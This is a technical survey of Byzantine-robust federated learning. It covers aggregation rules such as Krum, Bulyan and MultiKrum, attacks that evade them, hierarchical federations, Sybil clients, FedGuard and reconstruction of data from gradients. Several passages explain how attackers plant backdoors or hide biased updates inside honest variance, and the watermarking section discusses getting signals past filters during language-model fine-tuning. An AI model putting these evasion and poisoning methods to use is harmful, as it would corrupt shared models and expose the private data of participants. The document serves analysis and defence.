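Honest updates estimate the same gradient, so they should lie close together. The server could therefore choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule tolerates one attacker but not two. In the example, one attacker could send −100 and the other −15.83. The rule would then choose −15.83, because it is the mean of all seven values and the mean has the smallest total squared distance to them.

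Alternatively, the server could check every possible group of n − f updates and use the group that lies closest together. Updates far from the rest would then have no influence, but the number of groups soon becomes unmanageable. Seven workers, including two attackers, give 21 groups, while 51 workers, including 12 attackers, give about 159 billion.

Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, gets most of the benefit more cheaply. It gives each update V_i a score,

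s(i) = sum of ‖V_i − V_j‖² over the n − f − 2 updates V_j nearest to V_i

and the update with the lowest score wins. The server has to compare every pair of updates, so its work grows with the square of the number of workers, but only in proportion to the number of parameters. In the example, n − f − 2 is 3. The update 0.9 has its nearest neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, so its score is 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.0725. An attacker at −10 has one neighbour at distance zero, the other attacker, but must also count two honest workers more than 10 away.

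| Update | Score if both attackers send −10 | Score if both attackers send 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.2525 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.0725 | 0.0725 |
| 1.0 | 0.1025 | 0.1025 |
| 1.05 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 1.35 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Each attacker | 233.3 | 0.04 |

Against −10, Krum picks 0.9.

The proof that Krum works requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so with two attackers it needs at least seven workers. Among the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours of any update, at most f are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. When that number is positive, Krum can select an attacker's update only if it is reasonably close to some honest ones.

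The proof also requires the gradient to be large compared with the noise in honest estimates, which is a harder condition to meet. Under that condition, Krum is resilient in Blanchard and colleagues' sense, meaning that its output points, on average, roughly the same way as the true gradient and doesn't fluctuate too wildly. For seven workers and two attackers, their formula requires the gradient to be more than 7.35 times the standard deviation of an honest update. In the example, the honest values have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.21, a ratio of only 4.7. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the example, although Krum worked well against −10.

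Workers can improve the ratio by computing each gradient on more data. The standard deviation falls with the square root of the batch size, so batches about two and a half times as large would be enough here. But gradients usually shrink as training approaches a good solution, which makes the condition harder to satisfy.

### Small shifts in many parameters

Now suppose both attackers send 0.7, the lowest honest value. Each of the three copies of 0.7 has two others at distance zero, so they get the lowest score, 0.04, and Krum picks 0.7. The attackers' values don't look suspicious because an honest worker sent the same number, but Krum's output is 30% below the honest mean.

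| Rule | Attackers send −10 | Attackers send 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.14 | 0.91 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped from each end | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Krum | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The plain mean, which was useless against −10, is now the closest of the four to 1.0 because it spreads the attackers' small shift over all seven workers, while Krum's output includes the full shift.

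*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) turned this weakness into a general attack. The attackers make a small change to every parameter and repeat it in every round. These changes add up over time, while honest noise points in different directions and mostly cancels out. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must make large changes to do harm.

The attacker first estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter. Since the method assumes that all workers draw their data from the same source, the attacker can estimate both from the workers it controls, without seeing anyone else's update. All corrupted workers then send μ + zσ, where z must be small enough that some honest values exceed the attacker's value, so that it can be the median. For 50 workers of whom 24 are corrupt, a majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest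 values above its own. If the values follow a normal distribution, z can be about 1.75.

A rough calculation shows why Krum fails in large models. If honest updates vary independently with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters, the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ². An update shifted from the honest mean by σ in every parameter is also about 2dσ² from a typical honest update. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its 37 nearest neighbours. An honest update scores about 74dσ². If the attackers all submit the same shifted update, each copy has 11 neighbours at distance zero and 26 honest ones, so it scores about 52dσ² and Krum selects it for having the lowest score. Noise across thousands of parameters puts honest updates fairly far from one another, so an attacker can shift an update considerably without making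 it more distant than an honest one.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 workers on two small image tasks. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained a network of nearly 80,000 parameters. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained one of about a million. Without an attack, the networks reached 96.1% and 59.6% accuracy respectively. They also tested Bulyan, a 2018 rule intended to repair a weakness in Krum. Because Krum measures total distance, an attacker can hide a large change to one parameter among many normal ones. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of likely candidates, then takes a trimmed mean of each parameter across that set.

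On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the workers corrupt and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under a trimmed mean. Plain averaging did best, as in the worked example, with a fall of 28%. These must be relative falls, since the model started at 59.6%, so accuracy under Krum ended at around 20%, where guessing would give 10%. Even with 5% of the workers corrupt, accuracy under Krum fell by a third. A server still can't safely return to averaging, because the attacker could have one worker send an enormous value while the others continue the subtle attack.

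Bulyan's poor result follows from its selection step, which keeps 27 of the 51 updates for the trimmed mean. If all 12 corrupted updates are among those 27, the attackers' share rises from 24% to 44%.

The same method can plant a backdoor. The attacker trains its copy of the model to respond to a trigger, with a penalty for moving away from the honest parameters, and then limits every change to the permitted range. In tests with 12 corrupt workers, the trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image, meant to make the model choose class 0. On CIFAR-10, it worked for 95% of marked images under Krum, 84% under Bulyan and 81% under the trimmed mean, but only 7% under averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, which an operator training a new model might not notice. On the easier MNIST task, accuracy fell by less than one point under the robust rules, and the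 trigger almost always worked.

By the formula for z, 12 attackers among 51 workers can count on escaping detection only with shifts of up to about 0.6 standard deviations, but the tests of lost accuracy used shifts of 1 and 1.5. The attack evidently did damage beyond the range the formula guarantees. The network was also weak for its time, classifying only 59.6% of CIFAR-10 correctly, and a model that barely learns the task may be easier to disturb. For both reasons, the percentages are better read as a record of those experiments than as estimates for current networks. Whatever the exact percentages, a rule based on distance can't recognise a bias smaller than the normal variation among honest workers.

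### Momentum, bucketing and mixing

All the defences that Baruch and colleagues attacked judged each round separately, so a worker whose updates were slightly too low a thousand times in a row looked no worse than one that had done this once. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed in 2021 that this is a basic limitation. As Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, a rule whose output stays the same when the updates are shuffled can't guarantee successful training without further structure.

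Worker momentum brings in the past. Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of its latest gradient:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × new gradient

Bolatov and colleagues use a momentum weight of 0.9. If the noise is independent from round to round and the model changes slowly, averaging with this weight reduces the standard deviation of honest updates to about 23% of its original value. A shift that was one standard deviation is now more than four standard deviations, and a robust rule can reject it. The attacker can still hide a smaller shift inside the tighter cluster, but it does less harm.

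Averaging gradients over time can't help when honest workers differ for lasting reasons. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients will send different gradients from a children's hospital in every round, so the difference remains after averaging. Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing address such non-IID data by averaging across workers before applying the robust rule.

In bucketing, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in 2022, the server puts the workers into small groups, averages the updates in each, and gives only the group averages to the robust rule. Averaging partly offsets unusual but honest updates, so they stand out less. However, one attacker contaminates its whole group. If the server divides seven workers into three pairs and leaves one alone, two attackers can spoil two of the four groups, and the honest groups no longer have a majority. Using larger groups evens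 out more of the variation among honest updates but reduces the number of attackers the system can withstand.

Nearest-neighbour mixing chooses the groups by similarity. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including the update itself, then applies Krum or another rule. In the worked example, each average covers five values. If the attackers send −10, the five values nearest each honest update are the honest ones, so every honest update becomes exactly 1.0 and Krum returns the right answer. If the attackers send 0.7, the seven updates become 0.8 three times, 0.87 twice and 1.0 twice, and Krum picks 0.8. Mixing reduces Krum's error from 0.3 to 0.2, but the attackers still have some influence because their values are close enough to the honest ones to be included in the averages.

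Bolatov and colleagues combined mixing and momentum, and also had the server scale the combined update to a fixed length before applying it. Attackers can then influence the direction of a step but not its size. They tested the method on non-IID data by sorting MNIST by digit and dividing it among 20 workers, so that each saw only a few digits. When the three Byzantine workers sent the reverse of their true gradients, the method reached about 86% accuracy, compared with 77% to 79% for ordinary momentum with the same mixing and robust rules. The methods performed about equally against Byzantine workers that had false labels or that behaved well at first and then turned malicious, so most of the protection in those tests probably came from the parts the methods shared.

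They also trained a tiny language model, of about 0.4 million parameters, to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. Its perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next characters at each step, fell from over 60 to between 10 and 11, even under a version of the attack by Baruch and colleagues. This shows that robust training can work for a language model, though this one is smaller than the CIFAR-10 network of 2019.

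### Why honest disagreement limits every rule

Better rules can reduce the error caused by non-IID data, but they can't remove it, because the server may be unable to tell an attacker from an honest worker with unusual data. Suppose five workers send 0 and two send 1, and the server knows that two of the seven may be Byzantine. If the attackers are the two that sent 1, the honest workers all sent 0, and a sensible rule has to return 0. If the attackers are two of the workers that sent 0, the honest values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.4. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so a rule that is right in the first case must be wrong by 0.4 in the second.

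Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure this kind of error with a robustness coefficient. It is the worst possible squared error of a rule, divided by the variance of the honest updates. In the example the squared error is 0.16 and the honest variance is 0.24, so the ratio is two-thirds. The same argument for any n and f shows that no rule can have a coefficient below

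f / (n − 2f)

and the limit grows rapidly as the Byzantine share approaches one half. When all workers draw from the same data, they can reduce the variance by using larger batches or momentum, and the error shrinks with it. With non-IID data, part of the variance remains however long they average.

The guarantee that Bolatov and colleagues prove for their own method has the same form. After K rounds, the smallest gradient the method has reached is at most

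a term that shrinks like 1/K^(1/4), plus 4κζ

where ζ measures how much honest workers' gradients differ and κ is a robustness coefficient (defined a little differently from the one above). At an ideal solution the gradient would be zero. More training reduces the first term, but the second stays where it is unless the honest workers have identical data. The factor of 4 belongs to this particular proof, and another method might achieve less, but the example with zeros and ones shows that some error of this kind will always remain.

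Disagreement also lowers the number of attackers that a system can survive. Robust rules are often said to work as long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues showed in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that this figure is too optimistic for non-IID data. They allow the honest workers' average squared disagreement to be as large as G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the honest mean gradient. The part G² is always there, while the other part grows with the gradient. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error once the Byzantine share reaches

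1 / (2 + B²)

This breakdown point is one half if B is 0, one third if B is 1 and one sixth if B is 2. The number of attackers a federation can tolerate therefore depends on how different its members' data are as well as on how many members it has. The operator may not be able to measure that difference when the data are private.

### MultiKrum

Krum keeps only one update, which wastes most of the honest workers' computation. People often prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the worked example with m = 5, when the malicious value is −10, MultiKrum averages the five honest values and returns exactly 1.0. When the malicious value is 0.7, it averages three copies of 0.7 with 0.9 and 1.0 and returns 0.8, which is better than Krum's result but worse than the median.

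Blanchard and colleagues suggested MultiKrum, which averages several updates, but didn't analyse it fully. Researchers used it for nine years because it performed well in experiments. In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues published the first proof that it is robust, with upper and lower limits on its coefficient. For 20 workers with three attackers, as Bolatov and colleagues tested, these limits put Krum's coefficient between 1.1 and 7.1, and MultiKrum's between 0.9 and 3.4 if it averages 17 updates. The ranges overlap, so the proof doesn't settle which rule is better in this case, although it gives MultiKrum the stronger guarantee.

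The analysis also shows that Krum's error can be large even with few attackers. With 100 workers and one attacker, the lowest coefficient any aggregation rule can achieve is about 0.01, but Krum's is at least 0.98. The error is large mainly because Krum relies on a single worker's update, with all of its noise, and the attacker contributes little to it.

Two implementations of Krum may behave differently in a test with few workers if their neighbour counts differ by one. Bareilles and colleagues count one more neighbour than the 2017 rule. In the worked example, their version would pick 1.0 against the first attack and 0.9 against the second, so the attackers would need a different value to fool it.

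### False messages and false data

A Byzantine worker can send any update, while a worker that poisons its data but runs the training program correctly can only send gradients that some data could produce. Earlier theory gave similar guarantees against both attacks for performance on the training data, but experiments kept finding that models did worse on new data under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning. Researchers didn't know whether this difference was real or appeared only because nobody had yet found the best poisoning attacks.

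Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, show that Byzantine workers can harm stability more than data poisoning does, at least in some conditions. Stability is how much the trained model can change when someone replaces a single honest training example. A stable algorithm can't depend too heavily on any one example, so a model's performance on the training data is a fair guide to its performance on new data. When f of n workers misbehave, data poisoning worsens stability by an amount proportional to f/(n − f), a ratio that stays below 1 as long as honest workers are in the majority. Byzantine workers can worsen it by an amount that grows like √(f/(n − 2f)), which increases without limit as their share approaches one half.

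The proof constructs an attack that poisoned data can't reproduce. Half the honest workers send a positive value and the other half send its negative. The Byzantine workers choose a value that makes the robust rule discard one of these halves. They also watch the other updates and switch to a completely different value if a single honest example changes, so changing one example alters the whole training run. A worker with poisoned data must choose its data before training begins, and the slope of the loss function limits the size of its gradients.

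The result applies to convex losses, which are much simpler than those of neural networks. The lower limit for Byzantine workers also holds only when they make up at least a third of the total. For smaller shares, which are more realistic in many systems, Boudou and colleagues have only numerical evidence. The distinction still matters in practice, because if a system could ensure that every worker runs the prescribed program, a Byzantine attacker could only poison data, which would be easier for a robust rule to handle. Poisoning would remain a threat, as it is in deployed federations.

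### Watermarks that pass through the filter

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) studies an attack by the server itself, using some of the largest models in this line of research. In its setting, companies or institutions jointly fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on their own data. A participant that may later want to prove someone has misused the model can train on watermarked text, in which the choice of words follows a statistical pattern that only the holder of a secret key can detect. The model picks up traces of this pattern. However, the watermarked updates resemble poisoned ones under robust aggregation, so a dishonest server can use the defence to erase the evidence.

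The study used 30 clients, two of which had watermarks, and models of 410 million, 600 million and about a billion parameters. Three of the four existing watermarks remained detectable under plain averaging. All three disappeared when the server used RandEigen, a recent robust rule that looks for outliers in random low-dimensional projections of the updates. Older rules with comparable guarantees failed to remove the same watermarks. They also have to analyse the variation across all parameters at once, which takes too much computation for a language model.

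The proposed solution, CamoMark, works much like the 2019 attack. Each client with a watermark trains a second copy of the model on its ordinary data to learn what an honest gradient looks like. It then adjusts the watermarked text's numerical representation, but not its words, until the resulting gradient resembles the honest one. The remaining signal is small in every round but always points the same way. Against RandEigen, the watermark stayed detectable for all three models on both datasets. The weakest result had a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, meaning that an unmarked model would produce a signal at least that strong about 5% of the time. Some results were far stronger when more clients had watermarks.

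This suggests how hard Byzantine workers are to exclude, though it isn't a defence against them. If a client can get a harmless watermark past a modern robust rule, a malicious client might be able to get a backdoor past it too. The study doesn't test that, and a change in the model's behaviour may be harder to disguise than a slight preference for certain words. Its experiment with non-IID data supports the theory more directly. When mixing was combined with MultiKrum, the watermark became easier to detect as the clients' data became more different, because greater variation among honest updates made the watermarked ones harder for the rule to single out. In preliminary tests on the same data, RandEigen rejected every client's update in some rounds, leaving nothing to combine.

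### How large the tested models are

| Source | Model | Parameters | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues | Digit classifier | About 80,000 | 51 |
| Baruch and colleagues | Photograph classifier | About 1 million | 51 |
| Bolatov and colleagues | Character-level language model | About 0.4 million | 20 |
| Huang and colleagues | Three existing language models, fine-tuned | 410 million to 1 billion | 30 |

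Blanchard and colleagues noted in 2017 that models could already have hundreds of billions of parameters. The networks that Baruch and colleagues attacked were at least a hundred thousand times smaller. The watermarking study used models much closer to that size, but its clients trained them with low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The server therefore had to compare far fewer numbers than the models have parameters. None of these tests involved training a large language model from scratch.

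Scale also creates an engineering problem that does not show up in the small tests. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all need the individual updates, which a ring all-reduce never gathers in one place. With the 800-megabyte gradient mentioned earlier, a server that applies Krum to 51 workers would have to receive about 41 gigabytes in each step and compare 1,275 pairs of updates before any worker could continue. Several servers can divide this work, but they still need access to each separate update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

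## Federated learning on devices and edge servers

A federation may include more devices than one central server can conveniently reach. Hierarchical federated learning therefore places edge servers, which are computers near the devices, between the devices and the central server. Each edge server combines the updates from the devices in its area and sends one result to the central server, which combines the results from all the edge servers. This shortens delays, but the central server no longer receives each device's individual update.

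### How a false update moves up the hierarchy

With equal groups and one round, averaging at edge servers and then at a central server dilutes a false update no more than averaging all the updates at once. Suppose 100 clients report to 20 edge servers, five to each. Every honest client sends 2, and one attacker sends −98. The attacker's edge server averages this with four honest values and gets −18, while the other 19 edge servers get 2. The central server averages these 20 results and gets 1, as would a single server averaging all 100 updates.

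However, averaging at the edge servers can hide an attack. Suppose ten of the 100 clients are attackers who each send −8 while the others send 2, which again brings the overall mean to 1. If the attackers fill two groups, the central server receives two reports of −8 and eighteen of 2, and taking the median would remove the error. If one attacker joins each of ten groups, the central server receives ten reports of 0 and ten of 2, so a tenth of the clients have contaminated half the reports, as can happen with bucketing. Only the edge servers receive the individual values, a −8 beside four 2s, so they have to do the filtering, and the central server has to trust them. An attacker who controls an edge server can replace the contributions of all its clients.

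Coverage areas may also overlap. A client within range of two edge servers can report to both, so its update counts twice.

### Tests with three and four levels

*Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Newcastle University (Alqattan, 2025), compared an ordinary two-level federation with hierarchies of three and four levels. Alqattan divided MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) unevenly among 100 clients. The three-level system had 20 regional edge servers with five clients each, and the four-level system added four servers between the edge servers and the central server. Every server used plain averaging. Each test had 1, 5 or 10 malicious clients, and some tests placed all the malicious clients where two servers' areas overlapped.

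Untargeted attacks, which try to make the model worse at everything, mostly failed. When ten clients gave their training images random false labels, the error rate on MNIST rose by only 0.2%. When ten clients reversed the signs of their model's parameters, they harmed the two-level federation considerably but the hierarchies much less. Alqattan concludes that averaging at several levels smooths out the false updates and helps the model recover.

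The experiment can't show that the extra levels were responsible for the recovery, because the deeper systems also trained for longer. The central server ran 20 rounds in every system, but the regional servers ran 40 in the three-level system and 120 in the four-level one. This gave honest clients more opportunities to repair the damage. The four-level system was also the most accurate of the federations when there was no attack, and Alqattan lists the additional rounds among the reasons. A two-level federation given 120 rounds might have recovered just as well.

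Alqattan also had regional servers reverse the signs of their models. Errors rose by at most 0.4% on the two easier datasets and by 3% to 4% on CIFAR-10. The paper's text describes up to ten malicious servers, but the plotted results are labelled in per cent, and 10% of 20 servers would be two. Two is more plausible, because reversing the signs of half of 20 similar models would bring the average close to zero and make the network useless.

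Backdoors gave the opposite result. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, while the backdoor worked more often as the number of malicious clients grew. It worked best in the four-level federation, followed by the three-level and two-level ones, and better still when the attackers were in an overlap. Honest clients can probably counteract a random attack because they have correctly labelled examples of the images it mislabels, but they have no examples containing the secret trigger with which to correct a backdoor. Extra rounds would then reinforce the backdoor without helping honest clients remove it, and Alqattan suggests that frequent aggregation amplifies targeted attacks.

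Overall accuracy can hide other targeted damage too. *A survey on vulnerability of federated learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on Fashion-MNIST in which 4% of clients gave false labels to one class. The share of that class the model recognised fell by 10%. With ten equally common classes, this alone would lower overall accuracy by no more than about one percentage point.

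### Neural Cleanse and adversarial training

Alqattan tested one defence against backdoors and another against a different kind of attack. Neural Cleanse, the defence against backdoors, relies on the fact that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a normal model classify images of every kind as, say, a shoe takes large changes to the images, but a small patch may be enough if the model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest such patch for each class and flags any class whose patch is unusually small. It can then disable the neurons that respond to the patch or retrain the model to ignore it.

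In the thesis, the central server applies Neural Cleanse to the finished model before sending it to clients, so it does not have to find the malicious ones. This substantially reduced the backdoor's success, though by amounts that varied with the dataset, the number of attackers and the depth of the hierarchy. The attackers did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who expected Neural Cleanse could choose a large or scattered trigger, which would leave no unusually small patch to find. Neural Cleanse also needs some clean images, which the operator of a federation may not have.

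Adversarial training protects a finished model against inputs altered to make it misclassify them. Clients create altered images, label them correctly and include them in their training. Without this defence, most of the attacks Alqattan tried caused error rates of 80% to 100%. With it, the average error on altered MNIST images was 4.0% with two levels, 6.7% with three and 2.0% with four, so adding a level did not always help. On CIFAR-10 the averages were still between 42% and 48%, and the defence also made the models worse on unaltered images. Alqattan did not test adversarial training against poisoning, so the results are not evidence that it would remove a backdoor.

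### Comparing the edge servers

In a second study, Alqattan tried to recognise malicious edge servers by how much their models differed. The model discrepancy score compares two models in four ways: by the angle between their lists of parameters, the distance between them, their lack of correlation, and a measure of divergence normally used for probability distributions. (Parameters can be negative and probabilities can't, and the thesis describes no conversion.) It scales each result to between 0 and 1 and combines them:

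score = √((a² + b² + c² + d²) / 4)

Squaring gives large differences more weight. Four values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.25 but a score of about 0.32.

Half of the 20 edge servers were malicious, either directly or through their clients. They filled two of the four regions in one arrangement and were spread over three in the other. Alqattan used the first-round scores to sort the servers into two groups, then measured how distinct the groups were with a silhouette score, where 1 is perfect separation.

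| Hierarchy | No attack | Attackers fill two regions | Attackers spread over three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 0.36–0.55 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.73–0.94 |
| Four levels | 0.57–0.60 | 0.72–0.93 | 0.56–0.74 |

With four levels and scattered attackers, the groups were hardly more distinct than with no attack, and some malicious servers were grouped with the honest ones. This is probably because the regional servers mix honest and malicious models and send the mixture back to both. This result is the best evidence in the thesis that extra levels conceal an attack.

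Even when the groups are well separated, the defender can't tell from the separation alone which one is malicious, and can't simply trust the larger group when half the servers are malicious. General agreement among the models doesn't rule out an attack either. The average discrepancy was lower under attack than in clean training because the malicious models resembled one another.

### How many clients an attacker can control

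Alqattan's smallest attack involved 1% of the clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that even this is far more than an attacker could realistically control in a large federation of phones. Earlier studies of untargeted poisoning typically assumed that attackers controlled between 20% and 50% of clients. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million devices to control 25% of them.

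They propose 0.1% of clients as a realistic maximum for data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts only the data on a device, and 0.01% for model poisoning, in which the attacker breaks into the device and chooses its update. To carry out model poisoning, an attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their protections, rent a network of hacked devices, or hide malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the training software, and could probably make more money by using the same access for bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of the clients, but could probably control the server too, and so would have no need to poison updates.

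The server also chooses only a few clients for each round. If 0.01% are compromised and the server picks 50 at random, a compromised client appears in about one round in 200. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the strongest attacks they could find or devise on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, on CIFAR-10, and on Purchase, a set of shopping records. With plain averaging, the models reached these accuracies:

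| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but their figures give reason for doubt. Elsewhere, they call a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service, and model poisoning did more damage than that on two of the three datasets. For FEMNIST, they also report a different pair of losses, about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning. Their measure also favours the defender because it records the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. A model that trained well and was then ruined would still score well, although a careful operator could restore an earlier copy.

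Larger rounds make averaging more vulnerable to model poisoning because they are more likely to include a compromised client, and one very large update is enough to corrupt the average. The tests used at most 50 clients per round, whereas real systems may use 5,000. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, a round of 5,000 has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them.

The case for simple defences is strong. In norm-bounding, the server scales down any update longer than a maximum length τ so that its length equals τ. With up to 1% of clients compromised, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Even when the strongest attack continued for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm-bounding. Limiting how much data each client can use was also effective against data poisoning, which depended on training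 with large amounts of false data.

Norm-bounding takes little more computation than averaging, while Krum would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round with 5,000 updates. Krum also reached only 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no attacker present, because the clients' data differed. An operator who expects few attackers has good reason to prefer norm-bounding.

Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss model poisoning as impractical in federations of organisations. They argue that banks and hospitals have contracts and professionally maintained software, and that in large data breaches the intrusion is brief and the attackers only steal information. The ShadowRay campaigns make this argument less convincing, because those intruders had the kind of lasting access that model poisoning requires.

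The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that small numbers of clients did limited untargeted damage under at least some defences or arrangements. *Back to the Drawing Board* does not cover backdoors, which Alqattan found more dangerous. Two of its four authors worked at Google, so they knew about real deployments but also had an interest in finding them safe.

### Fake clients

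The percentage of clients an attacker controls can also be misleading when a federation is small. At $25 a phone, buying 0.01% of a billion devices would cost $2.5 million, excluding software and staff. In a federation of 10,000 devices, about $25,000 would buy roughly a tenth of the clients, and attacks on norm-bounding became effective when attackers controlled 10% of clients.

A Sybil attack with fake clients could require even fewer resources, since one computer might imitate thousands of devices unless the server can detect them. The fake clients need no real data and can all send the same false update at the maximum permitted length, τ. If they make up a share p of the clients in a round, they can move the average by pτ in any direction the attacker chooses, and do so again in the next round. Norm-bounding doesn't limit the number of clients, so an attacker could increase p by creating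 more of them.

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already keeps fake clients out, for example by checking that requests come from genuine devices. They argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning. This is sensible advice, but their low percentages therefore depend on a defence they did not test. An attacker with real phones could also pass a check that only confirms that a device is genuine.

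In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use, citing applications that included Gboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has since added differential privacy to Gboard's training and that Apple has combined it with federated learning. Differential privacy often involves clipping each client's update, which is the same operation as norm-bounding, so it may also give some protection against poisoning. But a clipping limit chosen to protect privacy may not stop an attacker.

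### Defending against a malicious majority

Jiang and colleagues designed FedGuard for federations in which up to 90% of clients are malicious. They justify this figure by stating that attackers may already have compromised more than 90% of registered accounts on some mobile operating systems. However, they cite a study of how to detect fake accounts on social networks, which is poor evidence about the devices in a federation. The design still helps show what a defence against so many malicious clients would need.

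Rules that only compare updates with one another require most clients to be honest, so here the server needs an independent standard for judging updates. FedGuard gets this standard from a small set of examples known to be clean.

Before training starts, the server copies these examples many times and trains 100 practice models on them, some honestly and some with known attacks. It chooses one honest model as a reference and measures how far the other models' predictions differ from it on the clean examples. A simple classifier learns from these differences to separate honest models from malicious ones. Real clients must then train on the clean examples as well as their own data. The server tests every model they return and excludes those the classifier rejects. The idea comes from membership inference, which uses a model's confidence on an example to judge whether the model was trained on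 it. An honest client's model should be confident on the server's examples, while poisoning tends to reduce that confidence.

In tests on strongly non-IID data, FedGuard reached 92.9% accuracy on MNIST, 84.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 87.3% on a set of traffic signs when 27 of 30 clients were malicious and used seven kinds of attack at once. Averaging without any attackers reached 97.3%, 85.9% and 99.2%. In a smaller MNIST test with seven malicious clients and one honest one, FedGuard accepted no malicious models in ten rounds and reached 84.8% accuracy.

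That last accuracy is hard to reconcile with how the data were divided. Jiang and colleagues' setting normally gives almost all examples of a digit to one client, and Alqattan describes the same setting as leaving each client with only a few classes. One honest client among eight would therefore usually have seen one or two of the ten digits. The server's clean set adds only about seven different images, too few to include every digit. Rejecting malicious clients can't supply the missing examples, so the result needs independent confirmation.

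None of the seven attacks was designed to defeat FedGuard. A malicious client receives the clean examples too, so it could train on them properly and add a backdoor that doesn't change its model's answers to them. The tests measure how often the server accepted a client with a backdoor, but not how often a trigger worked in the final model.

Like Krum, FedGuard requires access to each client's separate contribution. It also requires a trusted server with clean examples that represent the task, and practice attacks that resemble the real ones. In a hierarchy, the edge servers would have to either be trustworthy enough to run the test themselves or forward every client's model separately, which would lose much of the saving in traffic.

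## Gradient leakage and secure aggregation

A server that sees each client's update separately can check for poisoning, but it may also be able to reconstruct the client's private training data from the update.

### Reading an input from a gradient

A neuron in a linear layer multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. Its error here is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. The gradient for each weight is this error times the corresponding input, and the gradient for the bias is the error alone.

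If the input is (2, 3) and the error is 0.5, the weight gradients are (1.0, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. An attacker can recover the input by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient, without knowing the weights or the right answer. *SSGD* (2020) gives the general derivation, which also holds when the neuron applies a further function to its output.

Gradients can also reveal the label. A classifier usually has one output per class and turns the outputs into probabilities. Under the standard loss, the error at each output is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. If the network predicts 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the third class is correct, the errors are 0.2, 0.7 and −0.9. Only the correct class has a negative error, so an attacker can read the label from the signs. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) used this leak to improve on earlier attacks.

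When gradients are averaged over several examples, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient no longer recovers an input. Suppose a second example has the input (4, 1) and an error of −0.25. It adds weight gradients of (−1.0, −0.25) and a bias gradient of −0.25. The totals are (0, 1.25) and 0.25, and their ratio is (0, 5), which matches neither input. But a real layer has many neurons, and some may respond to only one example in the batch. The division still works for those neurons.

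### Reconstruction by optimisation

Many image networks use convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at every position in the picture. Each weight gradient then mixes many inputs, and no single division can separate them. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced the calculation with a search. The attacker knows the model's parameters and the victim's gradient g, and starts with random noise as a guess at the input and label. The attacker computes the gradient g′ that this guess would produce and measures the mismatch

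‖g′ − g‖²

The attacker then adjusts the guess to reduce the mismatch, much as training adjusts weights to reduce the loss. After many repetitions, the guess comes to resemble the victim's data.

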